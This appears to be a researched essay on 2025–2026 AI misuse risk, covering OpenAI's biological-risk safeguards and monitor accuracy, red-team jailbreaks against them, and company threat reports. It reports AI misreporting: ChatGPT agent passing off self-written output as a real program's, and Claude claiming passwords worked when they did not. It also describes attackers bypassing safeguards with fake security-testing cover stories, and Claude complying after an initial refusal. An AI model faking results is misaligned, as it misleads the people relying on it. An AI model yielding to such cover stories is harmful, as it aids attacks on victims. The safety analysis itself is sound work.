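This is a good argument for not waiting for a dramatic jump. But it doesn't show which release reached the High threshold, and OpenAI could have made the same argument a few months earlier about o3, its reasoning model from April, which it still placed below High in June. The blog AI Lab Watch doubted that OpenAI had ever ruled out dangerous abilities in o3. The model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and the blog complained that OpenAI had never explained why o3 would not help a novice. If the complaint is right, OpenAI took its precaution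 late.

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, sounded more certain than the official text. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him dismissing the idea that models only repeat what a search engine could find. He wrote that this may have been true in 2024 but "is definitely not true today." Barak reasoned that the materials for a biological weapon are easier to get than those for a nuclear one, so safety depends more on how few people have the knowledge and the laboratory skill. He thought the agent without safeguards could narrow the gap in knowledge, but he did not say it could supply the skill, and OpenAI's tests suggest that it mostly couldn't.

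### The evidence on ChatGPT agent

The agent's most striking result came from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. It gave the agent ten questions from its World-Class Biology test, which draws on expertise that few scientists have. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

SecureBio had picked ten questions that o3 usually got wrong and that mainly required a thorough literature search, the agent's greatest strength. The questions were far from typical, since o3 scored about 44% on the World-Class Biology test in a later round, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On 15 hard virology questions, also chosen because o3 struggled with them, the agent did no better than o3. The result is therefore good evidence that the agent could find and combine obscure publications, but only weak evidence of a general advance in biology.

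SecureBio also gave the agent practical tasks on a computer. One simulated obtaining a pathogen by getting around an established control. The agent partly succeeded and avoided a common error that earlier models had made. It designed DNA fragments almost perfectly for a standard laboratory technique. But when it could not install a specialized biology program, it wrote its own substitute and presented the output as if it came from the real program, which a novice would have had trouble noticing.

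Two SecureBio virologists then spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found that a user could combine background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single request more easily than with earlier models. This would save effort for a malicious user, but it's hard to turn into a score.

The results were less worrying on the question sets that OpenAI ran itself. One set used 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organization FutureHouse, which describe published laboratory protocols with serious errors in them. OpenAI removed the answer options so that the model had to work out the fix itself. The agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model, but below the median PhD scientist (42%) and the scientists' consensus score (54%). OpenAI had previously published a score of 43% for o3 on this test, just above the median scientist. o3 fell below the median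 after a modest change in method, when OpenAI removed more cases in which the model might have found the answers online.

One set of unpublished questions tested know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. All the models scored above 63%, the mark needed to beat 80% of the PhD experts, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. On 350 virology questions with images, the agent did no better than its predecessors, though even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score.

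OpenAI also asked seven outside experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that would not refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, and that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would gain the most because they already had laboratory experience and judgement. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skill. The agent also made some errors of detail that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who persists despite such setbacks.

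The evidence of uplift is therefore strongest for people somewhat more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's definition. This fits OpenAI's claim that the model might be at the threshold and explains why the company could not say that it definitely was.

Better tests might have reduced the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* estimates that about half of OpenAI's biological risk evaluations were benchmarks, meaning closed questions that a computer can grade. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare across models, but like Anthropic's planning trial, they don't test laboratory skill. In June OpenAI wrote that it was investing in laboratory trials, in which novices attempt harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. It added safeguards without waiting for the results.

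### The weaker case for GPT-5

OpenAI was even more open about rating gpt-5-thinking High as a precaution. It described the model as still on the cusp of High and wrote that it chose the rating "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

SecureBio found the new model, gpt-5-thinking, broadly similar to o3, slightly ahead on some tests and slightly behind on others. OpenAI had also built a new test from 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories, with three deliberate errors to diagnose in each. gpt-5-thinking beat o3 on this test by one percentage point.

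So OpenAI gave the stronger safeguards to a model about as capable as one it had released without a High rating. The cumulative argument doesn't really explain this, because there was hardly a new step to add, but preparation does. GPT-5 was the first model rated High that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build products on its models, and running the safeguards there raised problems that the agent had not.

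The main problem is that OpenAI may not know who is sending a request. A developer might be collecting dangerous information, or one of its customers might be doing so without the developer's knowledge. OpenAI introduced an optional label that developers can attach to each end user, so it can block one person without cutting off a whole business. If OpenAI sees repeated dangerous requests and the developer declines to use the label, it may withdraw the developer's access.

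### Two ways to cause harm

Before designing the safeguards, OpenAI and outside biologists identified two main ways an attacker might use its models. In the first, which defines the High threshold, a novice acquires or makes a known biological threat and deploys it. In the second, an expert uses the model to create, modify and deploy a known threat. The experts OpenAI consulted raised this second pathway as a further concern, and the company decided to guard against it too, although its definition of High did not require it to.

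OpenAI then broke the work into stages, using a respiratory virus as its example, and looked for "critical" steps. A step is critical if failing at it would force an attacker to give up or lose a lot of time, if many kinds of attacker would need it, and if AI could play a central part in completing it. OpenAI concluded that a successful attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. Anthropic had made the same assumption about ASL-3, and both companies concluded that the priority was to stop universal jailbreaks.

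The analysis also produced three categories of content. Weaponization covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as help planning an attack. High-risk dual-use biology covers detailed help in designing, modifying or growing an organism that can reproduce, which a vaccine researcher might need as much as an attacker. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all weaponization requests and to give only high-level answers to dual-use questions where details could be dangerous.

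Training did not make all of the agent's answers safe, so OpenAI also relied on monitors to catch the rest. When OpenAI tested the agent on prompts that people with relevant PhDs had written to defeat it, 87.9% of its answers were safe. On a selection of risky prompts resembling real traffic, 96.9% were safe.

### How the monitors work, and what they cost

OpenAI monitors every conversation with the agent in two stages. First, a fast classifier detects whether the conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the answer into one of the categories and determines whether the user may see it. The monitors cover the user's messages, the agent's exchanges with outside tools, and the final answer.

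Recall and precision measure how well such a system performs. Recall is the share of relevant material that it catches, and precision is the share of what it catches that is relevant. A monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall but very low precision.

The topic classifier has a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737. For every 1,000 conversations about biology, it would pass 960 to the second stage and miss 40. It would also pass on about 340 conversations that aren't about biology. Those mistakes do little harm, since they only cause the reasoning model to run unnecessarily.

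Mistakes at the second stage matter more. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647. If 1,000 of the answers were dangerous, it would catch 838 and miss 162. It would also flag about 460 harmless answers, more than a third of all the answers it flagged. OpenAI wrote that it had prioritized recall and that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

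Ordinary conversations are much easier to judge than that test set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases that biologists had to label by hand. The monitor should therefore make fewer mistakes per conversation in ordinary use. But dangerous requests are also far rarer there, which lowers precision. If 100 of 100,000 biology conversations were dangerous, a monitor that caught 84 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would block 999 harmless conversations, about 12 for every dangerous one it blocked. These rates are invented, but they show how a monitor can be right about nearly every conversation and still block mostly harmless ones.

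Biologists are the people most likely to notice when the safeguards are too strict. When 16 experienced testers with relevant PhDs tried to break the agent's safeguards, they sent in 179 submissions, 25 of which were complaints that the agent had been too cautious in a safe conversation.

OpenAI's remedy is trusted access, which gives vetted institutions in fields such as biodefence a version that answers dual-use questions in detail but still refuses to help with weapons. In both July and August, OpenAI said it was still building the programme, so legitimate researchers faced the restrictions before they could apply for trusted access.

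OpenAI also scans conversations for users who appear to be working on a biological threat. Human reviewers, including specialists, can ban them, and in extreme cases the company may tell the police. When OpenAI tested this process on two days of its testers' activity, the system flagged every active tester and staff banned them all. That's encouraging, but people paid to attack a system all day are easier to spot than a user who asks a careful question once a week.

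### How well the safeguards held

The model gave unsafe answers to 12% of the hardest prompts. If the monitor's failures were independent of the model's, the monitor would catch 84% of those answers, and only about 2% of the hardest prompts would produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. The figure for a skilled attacker could be much higher, because a trick that works on one language model may well work on another.

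The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI had given it unusual access, including to the monitors' private reasoning and the text of the content policy. The company patched all seven but had not yet sent the institute the updated system to retest. FAR.AI, a research organization, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the design relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way.

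OpenAI kept the same monitors for GPT-5 and did not test them again separately, but outside testers attacked the whole system. Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours on the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information practically useful for a weapon, and believed its monitor would have blocked all three. UK AISI found one jailbreak that got past every layer, which OpenAI was still patching when it published the results. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many alarms and been banned.

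OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent helps novices. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous pathogens and toxins, one with only search engines and similar resources and one with the agent as well. On abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, and found none.

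The quiz results are fair evidence that the protected agent does not greatly increase what a novice can learn in an hour. They don't rule out a smaller benefit, and they are barely relevant to the attacker in OpenAI's own threat model, who keeps asking questions for weeks. OpenAI nevertheless cited the quizzes as its reason for thinking that users could not piece together dangerous information over many sessions.

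### A safety case that rests on safeguards

AI Lab Watch pointed out a larger change in OpenAI's case for releasing its models. Before July 2025, the company argued that even an unprotected version of a model couldn't do enough damage. With the agent, it argued for the first time that a model was safe because of its safeguards. The blog calls such safeguards "load-bearing" because the safety case depends on them.

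OpenAI had anticipated this in April, when it wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence in their safety, and that it would soon need safeguards it could rely on. Relying on safeguards requires stronger evidence that they work, because every jailbreak matters once a model may be strong enough to help an attacker. Once OpenAI concedes that possibility, outsiders have good reason to ask for details.

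The blog mainly questioned whether OpenAI could stop users from persistently jailbreaking the system, and it expected banned users to open new accounts. OpenAI does have measures to catch people who return under another name, though it published little about how well they work. The blog also said it was unclear which test results would have worried OpenAI, and that criticism is fair. Anthropic set numerical thresholds for several of its tests before running them, and could be held to them, while OpenAI mostly presented scores beside human averages and then announced an overall judgement.

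OpenAI was vaguest about security. A High rating requires stronger protection for the model's weights as well as safeguards against misuse. OpenAI described a combination of access control, monitoring and limits on what can leave its systems, but didn't plainly state that it met the High standard. AI Lab Watch added that the standard is so loose that an outsider could hardly disprove a company's claim to meet it. It also faulted OpenAI for saying nothing about misalignment, but still ranked OpenAI's work roughly level with Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and above every other developer's.

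The ratings are evidence of substantial new work on misuse, which bears on whether it was crowded out. OpenAI said it had worked on its biological and chemical safeguards for more than a year, and it gave GPT-5 the full set even though it could have argued from its own tests that they were unnecessary. The agent did not reach High in hacking or AI self-improvement, the framework's other two categories, so OpenAI had to show that its safeguards worked only for biology.

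### What other developers did

Google DeepMind took a very similar step on 1 August 2025, between OpenAI's two releases. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached an early warning level for CBRN. The company could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, at which it would significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. It based its decision on tests by fifteen internal and external experts, who tried out attack scenarios and judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some stages.

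Google DeepMind released the model with filters, limits on how much each person could use it, monitoring and account bans. It was clearer than OpenAI about security, naming the level its protections met on a scale published by the research organization RAND. The safeguards also sometimes made the model refuse harmless requests.

By November, further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the critical level after all, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the early warning level, although it scored better on some biology benchmarks. Between the two assessments, Google DeepMind had revised its framework to judge how much additional harm a model would cause in the real world, rather than mainly what the model can do. That may well be a better test, but the change makes it impossible to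 tell from the two ratings alone whether the newer model is less dangerous. The company kept its CBRN safeguards in place anyway.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved later and explained less. It released Grok 4 in July without any safety information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, and testers soon got the model to give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities without publishing the results. Grok 4 was not obviously weaker in biology than the models OpenAI was rating High. In SecureBio's tests it scored 45.8% on written virology questions, against 46.0% for gpt-5-thinking, though it did clearly worse on World-Class Biology.

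xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, named malicious use as one of the company's two main categories of risk. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September and described training the model to refuse, a fixed reminder of the safety policy, and filters on what users send through the API. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) announced a stronger input filter. At the end of the year xAI (2025) acknowledged in its safety framework that advanced models without safeguards could make it easier to develop CBRN weapons. So xAI did build some of the same defences, but it documented them after its most capable model was already in public use.

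OpenAI drew on Meta's published safety framework when choosing which risks to track. But in July, as Transformer noted, Meta was still releasing powerful models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's monitors and bans depend on conversations passing through its own computers, and a person running a downloaded model can leave such checks out. OpenAI faced the same problem with an open-weight model it was preparing that month, and postponed the release for more safety tests.

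## What misuse did the companies report?

Anthropic and OpenAI both employ investigators who search for criminals and state agents among their users, ban them, and describe some of the cases in public threat reports. These cases are evidence of real attempts at misuse, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model could help someone do, whether or not anyone has tried. Most of the cases involve hacking, fraud, propaganda or surveillance rather than biology.

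Threat reports describe real users, so no one has to guess from a test how an attacker would behave. But the company that sells the model also finds the cases and decides which to publish, and outsiders can rarely check its account.

### Extortion, job fraud and ransomware

In the main case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, a criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data. Claude Code can run commands on a computer as well as write programs. Anthropic believes the thefts may have affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Claude analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and drafted the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000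 in Bitcoin.

The criminal had given Claude Code a file of standing instructions that included a cover story about authorized security testing. Honest security testers ask for much of the same help, but they have the network owner's permission.

Anthropic also found North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, in a scheme to fund the country's weapons programmes. Such workers used to need extensive technical training, but these seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without Claude. Ordinary work on the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of their activity. That work was misuse only because of who was doing it and where the money went, so a classifier that looks for harmful content would not flag it.

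A third case concerned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the announcement accompanying the report, Anthropic described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with Claude's help.

Anthropic concluded that AI lowers the barriers to sophisticated crime. The job fraud and ransomware cases support this fairly well, because the people involved apparently lacked the skills. The extortion case supports it less, because the criminal's instruction file contained detailed attack methods, so this person probably already had the skills and mainly gained speed. Readers can't examine the original evidence, because the ransom notes and attack summaries Anthropic printed are simulations.

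### A spying campaign that used Claude as the operator

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic named the group responsible GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

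The attackers built a software framework around Claude Code. After a person entered a target, the framework split the attack into small technical jobs and assigned them to several copies of Claude. The copies surveyed the target's network and looked for weaknesses. Once a person approved, the copies broke in, collected passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy agency. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

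Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post on the case, it says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person accounted for about 4% of the time in that example, well below the 10–20% human share that Anthropic gives for the campaign. The overall estimate must therefore include other work or use another measure. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests and did not define a unit of tactical work, so the figure is best read as a rough impression.

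Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It claimed to have obtained working passwords when they didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. People had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What security researchers doubted

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the shorter post, which had originally stated that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The corrected text gives thousands of requests in total, often several per second, so the original wording had exaggerated the speed perhaps a thousandfold. Anthropic had treated the speed as proof that Claude was working autonomously. Several requests a second is still faster than a person could type them, so the argument still holds, but such a large error did not help Anthropic's credibility with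 people who already doubted the story.

Critics most often complained that they had nothing to check. Security firms usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web addresses and file fingerprints that other organizations can look for on their own networks. Anthropic published none. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that Anthropic's report contained no actionable intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The news site BleepingComputer reported in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that Anthropic had not answered its requests for technical information.

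Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with organizations that have information-sharing agreements with it. Those organizations could use the indicators to protect themselves, but the public had to rely on Anthropic's account of what had happened.

Other critics accepted the basic story but questioned its importance. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared AI to older hacking toolkits, which are useful but never made hackers much more capable. It also questioned how useful the automation was if only a few of the roughly 30 attacks succeeded. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, couldn't believe that attackers get so much more out of these models than everyone else does.

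The success rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the same targets an ordinary team would have broken into. A spy agency may also be content with a few successes if they take little labour. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have needed about ten people. But he also told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework, which people had done, and he described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic". This is much more modest than the report's claim of an attack "largely executed without human intervention".

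Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. Anthropic's account is not enough to determine how much uplift AI provided.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, as The Stack reported in *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Meta released such models itself, and the break-ins could have happened even if he was right about Anthropic's motive. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model over a Chinese one, and speculated that they wanted the US government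 to notice.

Klein's public evidence of Chinese involvement included overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and activity limited to weekday office hours. He said there was further evidence he could not disclose. The attackers' choice of Claude looks less strange now that Anthropic has reported many more state-linked users from China and elsewhere, although that also relies on Anthropic's own account.

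### OpenAI's more modest cases

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. When it announced *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* in October 2025, it said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules.

The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ten cases, four of them probably from China. The ten include covert propaganda, hacking, deceptive job schemes, a scam from Cambodia and comment spam from the Philippines. In the October edition, OpenAI observed that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it, and that they increasingly used several models. One propaganda operation, which OpenAI had caught before and thought was Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators.

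The hacking cases from October are similarly modest. In *Cyber Operation: Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025), OpenAI describes banning accounts that sought help with malicious software. It linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups after seeing the users post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

Another case has better support from outside the company. In *Cyber Operation: Phishing and scripting support* (2025), OpenAI describes ChatGPT accounts used to help with phishing, or tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. The accounts' activity overlapped with that of two China-linked groups already known to security firms, including one that Volexity calls UTA0388. At least one email address used for a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

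Volexity had studied the group's attacks and concluded that the group used language models, partly because it made nonsensical decisions that a person probably wouldn't make. The Stack noted that Volexity, unlike Anthropic, published technical indicators. Evidence about this group comes from both the attacks and the attackers' ChatGPT accounts, so this is one of the best-supported cases of 2025, though ChatGPT's part in it was fairly mundane.

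OpenAI's account had changed little by February 2026. That month, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that attackers typically combined AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The scammers described in the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), wanted messages that were more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

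OpenAI mostly describes attackers who became more efficient, while Anthropic describes attackers who delegated the work to AI. The companies' products may explain some of this difference, since Claude Code was popular among the hackers Anthropic caught. Their choice of cases may explain the rest. It's unclear from the reports whether OpenAI had fewer autonomous attacks run through its service, noticed fewer, or chose to write about other things.

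### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases are a poor guide to what most attackers do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), three Anthropic researchers studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

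Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, which means going from one hacked computer to others in the same network. GTG-1002 was unusual because most attackers used the model to make tools and did the later work without it.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. They added these parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and companies want to catch such users early. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

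The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because they had enough detail to analyse. If investigators began keeping fuller records of serious cases, the sample would look more dangerous without any change in the attackers. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the mix of techniques changed only slightly. If many accounts scored just below the line for medium risk, a small rise in scores would have moved many of them over it. Guru and colleagues also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a hand-picked sample of banned accounts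 can't establish that.

More usefully, they found that an attacker's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was about as weak a guide. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because it had Claude carry out one stage of the attack after another. The score reflects Anthropic's judgement of what is dangerous, but the result still suggests that investigators shouldn't dismiss a user for seeming unskilled.

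### Seven kinds of harm in 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic's reporting had grown well beyond hacking. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (covertly training one company's model on the answers of another's). Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found.

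In the longest hacking case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software, and to rewrite the software until the products no longer detected it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) also describes a group that included Chinese undergraduates. In one month, its automated system produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Anthropic concluded that a sophisticated attack no longer reliably indicates that a state is behind it.

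The companies also reported misuse in other areas. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. A Chinese app studio used more than 4,700 fake dating personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and returned within hours to ask why the test had failed.

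Anthropic provided more information that outsiders could check than it had for GTG-1002. For example, it listed web domains and a network address for the dating scam. Microsoft had already published its own account of the method the Russian group used to attack hotel guests over Wi-Fi.

Anthropic also reported failures. In one case, Claude refused to produce a report for a Chinese security operation, then complied after further prompting and helped single out ten private citizens for police control. In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Closing the consultant's account stopped further design work on the Malian system, but the system kept running because it used local models.

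Anthropic also counts distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, as misuse. This is a different problem from the biological and cyber misuse that may have been crowded out. Anthropic reported that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had conducted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train their own models. OpenAI has complained of similar copying since early 2025, and Google published a threat tracker on it in 2026. Anthropic argues that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. But copying also hurts Anthropic's business, so the company would have good reason to fight it even if it didn't care about hackers or pathogens. Counting staff who work on distillation would therefore overstate Anthropic's effort against biological and cyber misuse.

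### The biological cases

The September report also contained five biological cases. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons.

The first case involved a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In the second, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The third was a grant application to study how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, overcome immune defences. The last two concerned the computational design of toxins, largely for medical purposes. All of this work could help in developing treatments, and some of it could also help someone make a weapon.

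Anthropic wrote of the researchers, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It described them as working scientists and withheld their names, institutions and countries. In its view, nobody can reliably tell a user's intent from highly technical requests that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Its suspicion came partly from the setting, such as the military research institute where the chikungunya work was due to take place. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain regions, and Anthropic gave that as its reason for closing the accounts in the two toxin cases.

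The safeguards had mixed results. The biological classifier blocked the requests about the chikungunya application. It also kept the bird flu researcher from using the stronger models. The researcher was left with Claude Sonnet 4, released without ASL-3 in 2025, and the small Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged gave mainly clerical help with analysis and planning. But Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the research explicitly aimed to weaken the virus. The toxin work also went mostly unblocked, because it involved new compounds and the classifier covered only known weapons.

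The people who worried Anthropic's investigators were professionals, some with state funding, whereas the threshold behind its 2025 safeguards concerned novices. This doesn't show that the company prepared for the wrong attacker, because a novice who gives up after the first refusal leaves little to investigate or write up.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The worrying cases were a minority even among users Anthropic already had reason to watch. Few other parts of these reports give a total to compare such cases with.

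Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do potentially dangerous work, but not that an attack is imminent. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

Someone then has to decide whom to trust. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are in an uncomfortable position when they make such value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight" (*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, WDBO, 2026).

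### What a company's own reports can establish

The reports are good evidence that both companies employed people to look for misuse and published some of what they found. Anthropic's dedicated threat intelligence team published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. OpenAI published its series for at least two years. For these two companies, that record counts against the strong version of the claim that automated AI research crowded out work on misuse.

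The investigations also led to new safeguards. After the extortion case of August 2025, Anthropic began to build a classifier for that kind of activity. After GTG-1002, it improved its hacking classifiers and started work on earlier detection. Guru and colleagues report that by June 2026, Anthropic's most capable models had safeguards that could block prohibited hacking requests in real time, and that security professionals could apply for exemptions. Anthropic's safety framework had no formal capability threshold for hacking, so this work went beyond what the framework required.

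This evidence doesn't show whether misuse received a shrinking share of attention. The companies' reports don't give the number of investigators, their budget, or their share of all safety staff, and a long report with dozens of cases may come from a large department or from a few people.

No one can work out the total amount of misuse from the cases a company finds. Suppose that 2,000 criminals use a model and the company catches 10% of them, or 200. If only 1,000 use it the next year and the company catches 30%, it will report 300. The published number will have risen by half even though misuse has halved. A reader can't tell whether misuse rose or detection improved without knowing what share went undetected, and the company doesn't know that either.

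A company cannot see some misuse. Attackers can switch to a competitor, and OpenAI described itself in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) as "one AI company among many". Attackers can also run a model on their own computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) that they would do this within a year and that the companies would lose sight of them. He was partly right. In 2026 a Chinese military researcher was running a private model alongside Claude, and the operators of the Malian system no longer needed Anthropic. But many criminals and spies still used the companies' services, perhaps because those had the best models.

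The reports are also weak evidence of uplift because, unlike the biological trials, they have no comparison group. An investigator who reads a hacker's conversations sees only what happened with the model. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth, but it has to guess how the same hacker would have done without AI.

Finally, a company's interests affect what it publishes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the September 2026 report came out, and an account of foiled spies makes a company's product look powerful and the company look vigilant. But admitting that a product helped someone rob a hospital or spy on dissidents is embarrassing, and a company could avoid that by not looking for misuse. Ranking developers by the number of abuses they disclose therefore tends to penalize the ones that search hardest.

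## Did governments keep misuse on their agenda?

Anthropic and OpenAI set and applied the thresholds for their own models and chose which malicious users to write about. Government documents are a partly separate record of which AI risks people took seriously. In 2025, the UK and the US renamed their AI safety institutes, the EU published a code of practice for the most advanced models, and California passed a law on catastrophic risk.

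### The UK institute drops the word "safety"

The UK created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and advise policymakers. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government argued that only governments could run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are misuse. Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

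Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described these as the priorities the staff "have always focussed on". The institute's record mostly supports him. Its list of past publications includes a May 2024 report on tests of models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities. However, the criminal misuse team was new, so the name change came with more work on misuse.

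The institute also kept working on misalignment. In the same statement, Kyle cited a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. In March 2025, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described one team working against misuse and two working against loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The institute needed separate teams because misuse safeguards are not designed to withstand a model that deliberately undermines them. One loss-of-control team studied how to contain such a model, and the other studied how to make models reliably act as people intend.

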